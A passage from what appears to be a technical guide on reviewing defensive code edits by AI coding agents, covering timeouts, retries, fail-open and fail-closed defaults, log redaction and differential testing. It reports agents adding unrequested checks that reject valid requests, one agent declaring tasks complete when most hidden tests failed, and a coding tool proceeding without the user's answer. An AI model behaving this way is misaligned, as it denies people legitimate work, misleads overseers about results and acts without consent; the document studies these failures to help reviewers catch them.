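*Resilient Microservices* (2025), a review of ways to recover from failures, suggests setting a timeout slightly above the 95th percentile of response times and adjusting it later from real measurements. That could suit a product page that can show a slightly old price when the current one is slow to arrive. With the same timeout, the edited `import_order` would decline almost 50,000 good orders a month. The right limit therefore depends on what the fallback does as well as on response times.

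A timeout based on measurements can also be too short. The Amazon Builders' Library article warns that a service's own figures leave out the time that messages spend on the internet. If almost all calls take about the same time, a limit at the 99.9th percentile is so close to the typical call that a small slowdown will trigger many timeouts, so Amazon adds some padding. One Amazon system had a timeout of about 20 milliseconds, which worked well except just after each new release. New servers had to set up a secure connection on their first call, and the timer included that time. The engineers fixed this by opening the connections before customers' requests arrived.

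A reviewer should also check what the limit covers. Some timeouts restart whenever a little data arrives, so a reply that trickles in can take much longer than the stated limit. Others don't include the time needed to look up the service's network address. If a library has no timeout setting, an agent may write code that runs the call in another thread and stops waiting for it after two seconds. The abandoned call continues to occupy that thread, so the server can still run out of threads.

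An agent that sees only the repository has no response times, so the round number it chose for the timeout is probably a guess. The shop should use response times from both busy and quiet hours, and from a period without a tight timeout, because a program that stops waiting after two seconds never records how long the slower calls would have taken.

### Retries when slow calls cluster

Slow calls tend to come together because they share a cause, such as an overloaded server, so an immediate retry is more likely than usual to be slow too. If slow calls were independent, two attempts in a row would both take too long in only 0.004 × 0.004 of cases, and the shop would lose 16 good orders a month.

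Suppose the fraud service has bad spells that add up to 0.5% of the month, or about 3.6 hours. During those spells, 60% of calls take longer than two seconds, compared with 0.1% at other times:

```
no retry:   0.005 × 0.60  + 0.995 × 0.001  ≈ 0.0040
one retry:  0.005 × 0.60² + 0.995 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0018
```

The overall rate of slow calls is still 0.4%, but one retry now leaves about 1,800 lost orders a month, more than a hundred times the number if slow calls were independent. The retries also send 60% more calls to the service during the spells, when it is least able to handle them. The original program handled this better because its caller kept the row and tried again later, when the spell might have ended.

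Amazon's guide calls retries "selfish" because each one takes more of a server's time to improve one client's chance of success. It recommends limiting the number of attempts, waiting longer after each failure (backoff), and adding a random delay (jitter) so that clients do not all retry at the same moment. *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rates the lack of such controls as a high risk.

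Retries multiply when several layers of a system each retry failed calls. In the Amazon guide's example, a customer's request passes through five layers, and each tries three times. If the database at the bottom starts to fail, it receives up to 3⁵ = 243 times its normal load. The guide therefore recommends retrying in only one layer.

An agent can break this rule without noticing, because the other retries may be inside a library. AWS documents that one of its client libraries already retries calls that time out. If a library tries each call three times and an agent wraps it in a loop that runs three times, one order can produce nine calls. The reviewer should check the library's default retry settings before approving a new retry loop.

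Agents may also add a circuit breaker, which stops all calls to a service for a while after repeated errors so that the service can recover. But if the program treats a blocked call as a fraud warning, it will refuse every order while the breaker is active, including those the service could have cleared. Amazon's engineers found that circuit breakers can be hard to test and can prolong recovery. They prefer to let clients retry freely up to a limit and then only at a fixed rate.

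### What a timeout leaves unknown

A timeout means only that no answer arrived in time. The request may have been lost, the remote service may still be processing it, or the service may have finished but its reply is late.

The difference matters most for operations that are unsafe to repeat. Suppose the shop adds a function that charges the customer's card, with a two-second timeout and one retry. The payment company takes the money after 1.9 seconds, but its reply arrives after 2.1 seconds. By then the program has given up and sent the request again, so the customer pays twice. The shop's own records may show only one successful payment, because the program never processed the first reply.

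Even a fraud check may be unsafe to repeat. If the service counts how often an address appears, checking one order several times could make an honest customer look suspicious.

The usual solution is to make the operation idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. The shop creates a unique number, called an idempotency key, for each payment and sends it with every attempt. If the payment company has already processed a payment with that key, it returns the original result without charging the card again.

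An agent can cause false rejections by adding this solution where the task didn't ask for it. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, asked four coding agents to extend small web applications, with and without a one-page file of rules. One rule required an idempotency key for any operation that a client might retry, and gave payment calls as an example. OpenAI's Codex CLI also required a key for operations whose tasks hadn't asked for one, such as issuing access credentials, so valid requests without a key failed.

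With the rules file, Codex CLI's pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, though all the tests it had written itself passed. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the task complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

Dhuri considers Codex CLI's interpretation defensible, because the file also told agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. The experiment shows that an agent can add a refusal that its own tests could not expose, but not how often this happens, because each agent attempted each combination of task and file only once. The studies in this section do not measure how often agents add timeouts or how many valid requests those timeouts cut off.

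### Conflicting limits

A time limit inside a function can also conflict with one outside it. Suppose the program that calls `import_order` allows five seconds for each order. The price lookup takes half a second, and the agent allows three attempts at the fraud check, each limited to two seconds. If the first two attempts time out and the third succeeds after 1.5 seconds, the function saves the order six seconds after it started. The calling program gave up a second earlier and kept the row for another attempt, which will create a duplicate order.

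An inner time limit that is longer than the outer one may never take effect, and library defaults make this easy to miss. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) reports that the Spring AI framework allows 60 seconds for a whole call to an AI model and up to three retries by default. If an agent puts a ten-second limit around that call, the program may give up before the framework has finished its first attempt. Another framework, LangChain4j, has a retry loop for ordinary calls but no retry setting for streamed OpenAI answers, so an edit that works in one place may fail in another.

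Programmers can avoid both conflicts with a deadline. The outermost program sets a time by which everything must finish, and each inner call gets whatever time remains. The function must also check the deadline before it saves the order, or it may still finish work that its caller has abandoned.

### Failing closed and failing open

The agent's edit fails closed, since it refuses an order when the check can't finish. Security engineers have argued for refusal since the 1970s under the name "fail-safe defaults", the principle of granting access only when a rule permits it, rather than whenever no rule forbids it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because an employee left off a list of permitted users will complain and get the list corrected, while an intruder left off a list of banned users may get in unnoticed.

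This is a strong argument for access control, but it depends on people noticing wrong refusals. A customer whose order fails a fraud check may buy elsewhere, and the refusal will look like a prevented fraud in the shop's records.

Wrong refusals can go uncorrected for a long time even in access control. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenEMR, a medical records system, that let patients open other people's appointments by changing a number in the request. The official patch searched for that number among the patient's appointments. The search returned a position in the list, starting from 0, but the patch treated 0 as "not found", so it could refuse a patient access to the first appointment on their own list. OpenEMR's developers corrected the patch almost two years later.

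The argument also leaves out the option of deciding later. When the fraud service failed, the original `import_order` postponed the decision, so no order went out unchecked and no honest customer lost an order. A reviewer should therefore check whether a refusal is temporary or permanent before debating whether the program should fail open.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake

The right default depends on who is harmed if the program wrongly refuses, who is harmed if it wrongly allows, and whether anyone can undo the harm:

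| What the program cannot find out | Harm from refusing wrongly | Harm from allowing wrongly | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient may open a record | The patient has to wait | A stranger reads private data | Refuse for now and report the fault |
| Whether an order is fraudulent | The customer and the shop lose a sale | The shop loses the goods | Keep the order and check it later |
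| Whether a feature is on | Customers lose a feature they use | Customers get an untested feature | Use the last known setting, or off for a new feature |
| Whether a customer has made too many requests | Customers lose the service | The servers do extra work | Allow, with a rough local limit |
| Where to find the fraud service | Orders wait until someone fixes the setting | Every order goes unchecked | Refuse to start |

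**Access control.** Refusing access is usually right, because once a stranger has seen a medical record, the disclosure can't be undone. An emergency can change this, because a doctor who can't see a patient's allergies may do serious harm. A hospital might therefore allow emergency access and review each use afterwards.

Liu and colleagues define two opposite errors in access control. In under-restriction, the code allows a request that the intended policy forbids. In over-restriction, it denies a request that the policy permits. A repair should block the reported attack without newly denying any legitimate request. They had eight models and two coding agents repair 46 real vulnerabilities, and tested the 2,735 patches that they could apply and build:

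| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the attack and kept legitimate use working | 1,925 | 70.4% |
| Left the attack possible but kept legitimate use working | 588 | 21.5% |
| Blocked the attack but broke legitimate use | 169 | 6.2% |
| Failed both tests | 53 | 1.9% |

Too little protection was about three and a half times as common as protection that interfered with legitimate use. The tests of legitimate use focused on the part of each program that the vulnerability affected, so a patch that refused valid users elsewhere might have passed. A reviewer should therefore test a security patch with permitted requests as well as with the attack, although the result doesn't support a general rule that agents deny too much.

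**Fraud checks.** The costs here are easier to compare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the 4,000 orders that time out is fraudulent and each fraud costs $500. Accepting all of these orders unchecked would cost the shop about $2,000 a month, while declining them costs about $32,000. Failing open would be cheaper until about 1.6% of the unchecked orders were fraudulent:

```
break-even share = $8 / ($500 + $8) = 1.6%
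```

That calculation fails if criminals can cause or exploit the timeouts. They might flood the fraud service with requests, or wait for an outage and then place many orders at once. Holding the orders and checking them later avoids both losses but delays the orders.

**Feature switches**, also called feature flags, let programmers turn a feature on or off without releasing new code. "Off" is a sensible default for a new feature. But if a switch has been on for a year and the program can't read it, defaulting to "off" removes a feature in use, much as the default tax rate of 0 removed the tax in the previous section. Using the last known setting is safer, provided the program also alerts staff.

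A rate limit caps how many requests each customer can make in a given time. If the program that counts requests fails, refusing everyone causes the outage that the limit was supposed to prevent. A limit on password attempts should still apply when the counter fails, because unlimited attempts help an attacker guess a password. Each server can keep a rough count of attempts to protect accounts until the main counter recovers.

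**Missing configuration.** If the fraud service's address is missing, the import program should stop at startup with an error that names the missing setting. An agent may instead write code that skips the fraud check so the program can run, or that rejects every order as suspicious. Either way, the code hides a mistake that staff could correct in a minute.

A wrong name in a security rule can have the same effect as a missing setting. In another OpenEMR case from Liu and colleagues, the official patch asked whether a user had the permission `prescriptions`, but the system stored that permission as `rx`. The patch blocked the attack but failed the test of legitimate use. OpenEMR's developers corrected the name about two months later. Checking at startup that every permission named in the code exists could have caught the mistake before any user did.

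Coding agents have timeouts and defaults of their own. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a user's blog post, describes how Claude Code asked him to choose between several approaches, then picked one itself when he hadn't answered within 60 seconds. It did this three times while he was still thinking. The default was to proceed, so a slow answer had the same effect as consent. Claude Code now proceeds without an answer only if the user turns the timeout on.

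### Two outages

Two large outages in 2025 show what can happen when nobody has chosen a sensible response to a failed check. Neither company attributed its outage to an AI coding agent.

The Google Cloud outage of 12 June began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota. New code in the program crashed worldwide on a policy with blank fields. The code was an additional quota check with no feature flag, according to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full. The crash had the effect of failing closed, because Google could not serve valid requests while Service Control was down.

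Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had turned off the faulty code everywhere within 40. But in some larger regions, many copies of Service Control restarted together, with no random delay between attempts, and overloaded the database they all depended on. Recovery in one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Google promised to put every change to its critical programs behind a feature flag that is off by default. It also promised to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that it can still serve requests when a check fails. Failing open makes sense for quotas, because a few hours of excess use does limited harm, but it would be dangerous for authorisation, which Service Control also checks. Google did not spell out that distinction in the report, and an agent told to "fail open" as a general rule might not make it either.

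Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, described a different failure on 18 November (Cloudflare, 2025). Its bot detection system loads a file of features, the traits a model uses to estimate whether a request came from a person. To control memory use, programmers had limited the file to 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use. Then a change to database permissions added duplicate features to the file and pushed it over the limit.

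This limit was a reasonable guard, but exceeding it triggered no sensible response. In Cloudflare's newer traffic-handling program, exceeding it caused an error that no code handled, and visitors received error pages. The older program kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots turned away large numbers of real people. As with the price of 0, the program had replaced a missing result with a value that had its own meaning.

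Engineers restored most traffic after about three hours by installing an earlier, valid version of the file. The program could have enforced the size limit without stopping the service if it had kept using its last valid file when the new one was too large. Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as carefully as data from users, and to review how its traffic programs behave when errors occur. Retries caused trouble here too, when they and a backlog of login attempts slowed Cloudflare's control panel again after the main repair.

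### A corrected fraud check

The best version of the agent's edit is shorter than the original edit:

```python
    # inside import_order
    if fraud.is_suspicious(email, price, timeout=10):
        raise OrderRefused("fraud check")
```

If no answer arrives within ten seconds, the caller receives `TimeoutError`, keeps the row and tries again later. `OrderRefused` once again means only that the service flagged the order. By the measurements above, about 500 good orders a month will wait, but the timeout alone won't cause the shop to discard any of them. The old contract set no time limit, so the owner should approve this one.

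The timeout occurs before `db.save_order`, so the function still guarantees that no order exists after an exception. A similar limit around `save_order` could break that guarantee, because the database might finish saving the order after the function had timed out. A test with a deliberately slow service, which a later section describes, can confirm that the caller keeps the row.

The caller should space out its retries and add a random delay, or the fraud service will receive the whole backlog as soon as it recovers. The owner also has to decide what happens if the service is down for days. The shop might accept cheap orders unchecked and ask an employee to check expensive ones. That decision involves the shop's money and its promises to partners, so an agent should not make it by choosing a value for `suspicious`.

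## Checking redacted logging

The edits in the last three sections changed what `import_order` accepted, returned or raised. Redaction changes none of these, nor the orders the function saves, so only the people and programs that read the log can detect it.

A log can have many readers. The *Logging Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, lists some of their purposes, including detecting attacks, monitoring sales, auditing changes to data and answering requests from courts or the police. Some companies also calculate bills from their logs. If the shop worked out each partner's commission by counting lines that begin "saved order", an agent that reworded the line would cut the commission to zero. Alert rules and scripts that depend on a log's wording are often kept outside the repository, so an agent can't find them by searching the code.

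### An edit that masks too much

Suppose the shop has added a second log line to `import_order`, which links each order number to a customer:

```python
    # inside import_order
    log.info("saving order: %s, %s, %s", email, row["product"], price)
    number = db.save_order(name, email, row["product"], price)
    log.info("saved order %s for %s", number, email)
    return number
```

The shop then asks an agent to protect customer data in the logs. The agent masks the address and the order number. It also changes the import loop, where `log.exception` used to record the full error:

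```python
    # inside import_order
    log.info("saving order: [REDACTED], %s, %s", row["product"], price)
    number = db.save_order(name, email, row["product"], price)
    log.info("saved order [REDACTED] for [REDACTED]")
    return number
```

```python
    # inside the import loop
    except Exception:
        log.error("import failed: [REDACTED]")
        keep_for_retry(row)
```

A week later, Ana Lopez complains that she ordered one lamp and received two. The database holds two orders under her address, 58213 and 58240, but it doesn't show whether she ordered twice. The old log would have settled the matter (shortened here):

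```
10:42:07 saving order: ana@example.com, lamp-12, 40
10:42:09 import failed, keeping the row ... ConnectionError
10:47:20 saving order: ana@example.com, lamp-12, 40
10:47:20 saved order 58240 for ana@example.com
```

The log has no "saved order" line for order 58213, so the connection probably dropped just after the database saved it, and the caller's retry created the second order. The shop owes Ana a refund and needs to fix the bug.

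In the new log, orders for the same lamp at the same price produce identical lines, and 20 import threads write to the log at once, so staff can't tell which entries belong to Ana's orders. Reverting the edit will help only with later complaints, because the program never wrote the masked details anywhere.

The edit also disables an alert. Suppose the shop's monitoring program notifies staff when more than 50 log entries containing "ConnectionError" appear within five minutes. In the ten-minute outage described earlier, orders failed at about 23 a minute, so the alert would have fired after just over two minutes. The masked entries don't contain the word, so the count stays at zero and staff aren't notified.

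OWASP's *Application Logging Vocabulary Cheat Sheet* proposes a fixed set of terms for security events, so that alerts can search for them reliably. That helps only if agents are told not to change the terms. A second alert that fires when "saved order" lines stop arriving would catch this outage even if the error text were missing.

### Why programs need redaction

The agent was responding to a real danger. *CWE-532* is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw that the non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains. It covers programs that write sensitive information to a log file, which often gives attackers an extra, less protected way to reach that information. In one example, a program logs a customer's name and card number together. In another, an error handler logs a whole user record, which happens to include the user's location.

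Such leaks still occur. An advisory of 14 October 2026 in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing describes a program for unlocking encrypted disks that logged the passphrases in plain text.

In *Towards Secure Logging*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 101 reports of security problems in the logging code of 63 projects. Redaction problems accounted for 43 of them, with masking missing in 36 and faulty in 7. The data-streaming system Kafka, for example, normally masked passwords in its settings, but if someone misspelt the name of a password setting, it logged the password in a warning about an unknown setting. The database system Hive redacted queries only after logging them.

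MITRE's catalogue also includes the opposite flaw, *CWE-778*, in which a program fails to record a security-critical event or leaves out important details about it. A masked log line might qualify if it concerns a failed sign-in or a suspected fraud, but not if it concerns an ordinary order. The OWASP Top Ten for 2025 puts both flaws in the same category, "Logging & Alerting Failures", so an agent that fixes one by creating the other leaves the program with a weakness in that category.

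MITRE's advice on logging failed sign-ins is easy to misread as a reason to leave out usernames. Its sample repair logs that a sign-in "by user" failed, without naming the user. MITRE also warns against including "unneutralized" usernames, which may still contain characters such as line breaks that an attacker can use to forge a log entry. But the same page lists a mail server that recorded neither the username nor the source address as an example of the flaw. An agent that copied the sample repair would therefore leave out a detail that investigators need, when it could have removed the line breaks and logged the name.

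### Sorting the data

OWASP's lists suggest three treatments for the data in the shop's programs:

| Treatment | Data | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never log | Passwords, access keys, encryption keys, card and bank details | A thief could use them, and staff can trace an order without them |
| Log in altered form | Session identifiers, names, phone numbers, email addresses | Staff need to link entries about the same customer, but seldom need to read the details |
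| Log as is | Time, order number, product, price, outcome, type of error, place in the code | Staff need them to reconstruct what happened |

What to redact is open to argument. SEI CERT's rules for Java allow card numbers in a log if the program encrypts them, while OWASP's *V16*, the logging chapter of its current verification standard, warns that payment details may have to be left out altogether. OWASP's cheat sheet treats email addresses as less sensitive than health data or government identity numbers. It suggests disguising personal data where nobody needs to know the person's identity or the risk is too great. A small shop might reasonably log unmasked email addresses and restrict who can read the log.

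It is harder to decide whether to redact IP addresses. *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs* (2024) describes a survey in which 87% of industry respondents considered them sensitive enough to need anonymising. Yet the UK Department for Education's *Logging application errors and information* lists the IP address as one acceptable way to record who performed an action. An agent can find respectable advice for either choice, so the owner should decide.

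Error text needs closer inspection because it can mix safe and sensitive data. The type `ConnectionError` and the line where it occurred reveal nothing about a customer. But in another case that Yuan, Wang and colleagues collected, Hive copied an entire row of data into an error message. A reviewer should check what the possible exceptions contain before approving full logging or full masking. OWASP suggests considering a separate file for details such as stack traces (lists of the function calls that led to an error). The shop could let fewer people read that file.

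The code that masks a value can also be far from the log statement it affects. OpenSSF's *CWE-532*, a page of a secure coding guide for Python, demonstrates a filter that masks sensitive values before the program writes them to the log. A filter like this protects lines that nobody has checked, but a careless pattern will damage many lines at once. A pattern that hides every 16-digit number to catch card numbers will also hide 16-digit parcel tracking numbers. The pull request won't show any changed log statements, so the reviewer has to compare the log output before and after the change.

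### Keeping records linkable

If the shop's database gives each customer a number, the program can log that number instead of the email address. `import_order` has only the address, so it needs another way to produce a stable label.

A hash function turns text into a string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, and calculating the text from the string is impractical. But someone who steals a log of hashed email addresses can hash every address from an old data leak and look for matches. At 10 million guesses a second, checking a billion addresses takes less than two minutes, and checking all 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers takes about 17 minutes.

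A plain hash is safe only when the original has too many possible values to guess. A random 128-bit session identifier has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at the same speed would take about 10²⁴ years. So OWASP's advice to log session identifiers as hashes makes sense, but an agent should not extend it to email addresses.

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so an attacker who lacks the key can't test guesses. Python supports a standard method called HMAC:

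```python
import hashlib, hmac

def customer_tag(email, key):
    digest = hmac.new(key, email.lower().encode(), hashlib.sha256)
    return digest.hexdigest()[:16]
```

`import_order` can then log the tag in place of the address:

```python
    # inside import_order
    tag = customer_tag(email, LOG_KEY)
    log.info("saving order: %s, %s, %s", tag, row["product"], price)
    number = db.save_order(name, email, row["product"], price)
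    log.info("saved order %s for %s", number, tag)
    return number
```

With one key, Ana's tag might be `7c1e90b2d4f8a635`. When she complains, an employee enters her address in a small internal tool, which calculates the tag and searches the log for it. All the entries about her orders appear together, as they did before. The function converts the address to lower case only for the tag, so a search works whichever letters Ana capitalises, and the shop still saves her address as she typed it.

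The tag needs enough characters to distinguish customers. With 16 characters, the chance that any two of a million customers share a tag is about 1 in 37 million. With four, each tag would be shared by about 15 customers on average.

An agent can get the key wrong in ways that a quick test won't reveal. If the program creates a new random key each time it starts, Ana's tag changes with every restart. Python's built-in `hash` function has the same fault, because by default it gives the same text a different value in each run. Two programs that use different keys can't link their records. A shop that replaces its key must keep the old one to search old logs. The key must also stay out of the repository and the log, since anyone who has it can start guessing again.

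The position of the new code also matters. `import_order` calculates the tag before saving the order because an exception after the save would lead to a duplicate. A missing key, like a missing service address, should stop the program at startup.

Even a keyed hash doesn't make the log anonymous. An employee who knows that a colleague bought a lamp at 10:47 could find the colleague's tag and then every other order under it. The log still needs access controls and a deletion date. The change also ends direct searches by address, which were part of the contract. Before it takes effect, the owner must approve it and staff need the search tool.

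The import loop should go back to `log.exception` if the error messages contain no customer data. If they do, the program can write the exception's type and location to the main log, which is enough for the alert to work.

### Evidence about agents

No published study appears to measure how often coding agents redact too much, but *Privacy-Preserving Redaction of Diagnosis Data through Source Code Analysis* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports that other automatic redaction tools can remove critical diagnostic information, disclose sensitive data, or do both. Zhou and colleagues found that they could reduce both kinds of error by tracing each log message back to the code that wrote it and checking whether its data came from a sensitive source.

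A variable's name is a weaker clue to whether its value is secret than where the value comes from. Datadog's *Clear text logging* rule for Dart code flags printed or logged variables named `password`, `token`, `secret` or `key`. But a variable called `key` might hold an encryption key or just the label of a table column, and an agent told to clear every warning could easily mask the value in both cases.

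Yuan, Wang and colleagues tested whether eight models could recognise the problems they had collected. Given only the code, the models correctly classified between 2.5% and 25% of the redaction problems. The models were small or are now old. They may also have noticed some leaks but classified them as exposed data, a neighbouring category. Every case was a real security problem, so the scores don't show how often a model would mask harmless data.

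In the largest study of agents' logging, Ouatiti and colleagues compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in 81 repositories. Agents changed logging less often than people in 58.4% of the repositories and more often in 37.7%. In the median repository, agents changed it about 16% less often.

The study also reports that agents did not carry out 67% of constructive logging requests. That figure appears to rest on only 15 pull requests whose task descriptions mentioned logging, and agents complied in five of them. Where a repository's instruction file asked for logging, agents complied in 3 of 36 pull requests, but some of those agents may never have received the file. This is too little evidence to estimate how well agents follow written instructions in general.

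People made 72.5% of the later changes to log statements in agents' pull requests, which Ouatiti and colleagues describe as a hidden maintenance burden. But people also made 99.5% of such changes in their own pull requests, and they revised their own logging slightly more often, so the 72.5% isn't evidence that agents' logging needed more work. The study counted log statements without examining what they masked, so it can't show whether agents redact too much or too little.

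In its data, only about 2.2% of pull requests, whether by agents or people, received a review comment about logging. A reviewer who wants to catch a masked order number will probably have to look for it deliberately, by importing one test order, making another fail, and checking that staff can find both and that the alert still fires.

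## Comparing the program before and after the edit

A differential test runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares what they do. It works well for checking added guards because the old version supplies the expected results, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess in advance which inputs a new guard will reject. The reviewer still needs the program's contract to judge whether the differences the test finds are acceptable.

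The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect real inputs that the contract allows.
2. Run the old version on them twice, to find results that vary by themselves.
3. Run the old and new versions from the same starting state.
4. Compare return values, exceptions, stored data, calls to other services, log lines and running time.
5. Make the database, the fraud service and the input fail in turn, and compare again.
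6. Classify each difference as a behaviour-preserving safeguard, a deliberate change or a regression.

### Running both versions

For `import_order`, the best inputs are rows from the partners' original files. The shop's order table is a poorer source because it lacks the rows the function rejected. The test should also pass each row in the form the real caller uses. Converting every row to a `dict` would hide the edited function's failure on `sqlite3.Row` objects.

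Replaying old orders on the live system would create duplicates, so each run needs a test database and a stand-in for the fraud service:

```python
class FakeFraud:
    def __init__(self, delay=0, flagged=()):
        self.delay, self.flagged, self.calls = delay, flagged, []

    def is_suspicious(self, email, price, timeout=None):
        self.calls.append((email, price))
        if timeout is not None and self.delay > timeout:
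            raise TimeoutError
        return email in self.flagged

def observe(version, row, setup):
    db, fraud, log = setup()    # fresh copies in the same starting state
    start = time.perf_counter()
    try:
        outcome = ("returned", version(row, db, fraud, log))
    except Exception as error:
        outcome = ("raised", type(error).__name__)
    seconds = time.perf_counter() - start
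    return outcome, db.orders(), fraud.calls, log.lines, seconds
```

The stand-in compares a simulated delay with the time limit instead of waiting, so a test of a 15-second answer finishes immediately. The shop still needs one test against a deliberately slow server to confirm that the real fraud-check library enforces its time limit.

The reviewer calls `observe` with each version on every row and compares the results part by part. Comparing only the return values would miss several of the agent's edits. After the `.lower()` edit, both versions return the same order number, but the new one has saved `ana@example.com` instead of `Ana@example.com`. With the price handler, the list of calls shows a price of 0 going to the fraud service.

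Some results, such as times and random identifiers, differ even between two runs of the same version. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran each test 20 times on both versions and kept it only if it passed every time on one and failed at least once on the other. In AutoPatchBench, its benchmark for AI-written security fixes, Meta (2025) ran each input three times and ignored any value that changed between runs. It also ignored every field with "build" or "time" in its name because those had caused false alarms, but a reviewer who copied that rule would also ignore a field called `timeout`.

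Running time always varies a little, so the reviewer should compare the typical and the slowest times over many runs.

### Injecting faults

Ordinary rows seldom make anything fail, so the agent's price handler could match the original on a million of them. Fault injection means causing failures on purpose, to run the code that handles them. These faults are useful for `import_order`:

- The price lookup fails once, or keeps failing, while saving still works.
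- The database saves the order, but the connection drops before it returns the number.
- The fraud service answers after 3 seconds, after 15 seconds, or never.
- The row lacks a column, or holds a null where the function expects text.

Each test should introduce only one fault. If a row meant to test the price lookup also lacks a phone number, the agent's new validation rejects the row before the lookup, so the faulty price handler never runs.

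After each fault, the test should restore normal service, let the import loop retry the rows it kept, and count the orders. Every valid row should produce exactly one order. The original function fails this test when the connection drops after a save, which is how Ana Lopez received two lamps. If the edited function fails in the same way, a differential test won't find the bug, because it only detects differences between the two versions.

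The table shows the results for the original function, the agent's edits from the last four sections, and the repaired versions. Every row includes a phone number so that only the feature under test can trigger a refusal.

| Test | Original | Agent's edit | Repaired edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary row | Order saved, address in log | Order saved, customer masked in log: regression | Order saved, customer tag in log: deliberate change |
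| `o'brien@example.com` | Order saved | `OrderRefused`: regression | Order saved |
| `ana@` | Order saved | `OrderRefused`: regression | `OrderRefused`: deliberate change |
| Connection drops during one price lookup | Exception, row kept | Order saved at price 0: regression | Order saved at the right price: safeguard |
| Price lookups keep failing | Exception, row kept | Order saved at price 0: regression | Exception, row kept |
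| Fraud service takes 3 seconds | Order saved | `OrderRefused`: regression | Order saved |
| Fraud service takes 15 seconds | Order saved | `OrderRefused`: regression | `TimeoutError`, row kept: deliberate change |
| No `email` column | `KeyError`, row kept | Same | Same |

Both edits refuse `ana@`, but the verdicts differ because the owner approved the second refusal and never heard about the first. The test can't show whether the owner approved a refusal. The other deliberate changes in the table are also assumed to have the owner's approval.

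### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the new version behaves differently on a share *p* of inputs. The chance that *n* independent runs show no difference is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.1%, so at 1,000,000 orders a month, up to about 1,000 could still be affected.

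The number of clean runs needed depends on the cost of a wrong refusal. The stricter email check in the earlier calculation paid for itself only if it refused less than 0.1125% of valid orders, and about 2,700 clean runs would bring the bound below that figure. To rule out more than ten wrong refusals a month, an owner would need about 300,000 clean runs.

A small sample is only weak evidence that a test is reliable. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a test that has caught all 32 of the deliberately faulty programs it was run on. The upper bound on its miss rate is 8.9%, so the test might still miss about one faulty program in eleven.

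The formula assumes independent runs, and rows from one partner are not independent. If that partner's order form requires a phone number, 3,000 of its rows will all pass the agent's new phone check, even if every row from another partner would fail. The sample should therefore cover all partners and a long period. Even then, the bound applies only to the kind of traffic in the sample, so it doesn't cover a partner who joins next month or the hours when the database is down.

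### Valid inputs that ordinary traffic misses

Suppose one order in 10,000 has an address with an apostrophe. A random sample of 3,000 orders will contain none of them with probability 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the test will probably show no difference even though the new check rejects 100 customers a month. This is consistent with the bound, because the 0.01% of orders affected is well below 0.1%.

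The simplest remedy is to test every input instead of a sample. If each run takes a millisecond, replaying a month's million orders through both versions takes about half an hour. For a slower program, the reviewer can group the inputs by shape and test one from each group. For example, replacing every run of unaccented letters with `a` turns `ana@example.com` into `a@a.a` and `o'brien@example.com` into `a'a@a.a`, so the two addresses fall into different groups. This replacement hides differences in length, such as that between `.com` and `.international`, so the reviewer should also test the longest and shortest values.

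Even a complete history lacks inputs that nobody has sent yet. To cover those, the reviewer can write valid inputs that each new condition would reject. Tests aimed at the changed code seem to find more differences in behaviour than general tests do. Wang and colleagues had a model write tests for functions that led to the changed code, and these exposed a difference in 56 of 133 patches (sets of code changes). Two general test generators exposed none. The comparison overstates the targeted method's advantage, because one general tool produced tests for only 3 of the patches and the other for 40.

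### Why a passing test suite is weak evidence

Wang and colleagues measured how much a project's tests can miss, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The benchmark counts a problem as solved if the agent's patch passes the test files that human developers changed along with their own fix. Three agents had together produced 877 passing patches.

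When Wang and colleagues ran all of the projects' tests, 68 of these patches (7.8%) failed. The tests they generated exposed behaviour that differed from the human fix in 260 patches (29.6%), and the projects' own tests had missed 215 of those. In one case, a mathematics library raised a false error about imaginary coordinates when a certain option was off. The agent's patch stopped the error by skipping the check whenever the option was off, so the library began to accept coordinates that really were imaginary.

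A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Many of the problem reports were too vague to establish what the program should do. A reviewer who has already worked out the contract should be able to decide more often.

In 13 of the 77 inspected patches, the difference came from code for extra situations, such as special cases and additional safety checks. Wang and colleagues say this extra handling could make a program more robust, but could also be unnecessary or introduce new defects. Overall, the agents' patches changed something the human fix left alone in 21 cases, and omitted a change it made in only 4.

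*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) found such differences in behaviour more often in passing patches from more recently released models. The differences affected ordinary behaviour in about a third of the patches, and edge cases in about a third. In contrast to the earlier finding, more patches lacked something in the human fix (about 20%) than contained unrelated changes (just over 10%). Some of these differences may be reasonable readings of a vague task.

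### Tests that agents write

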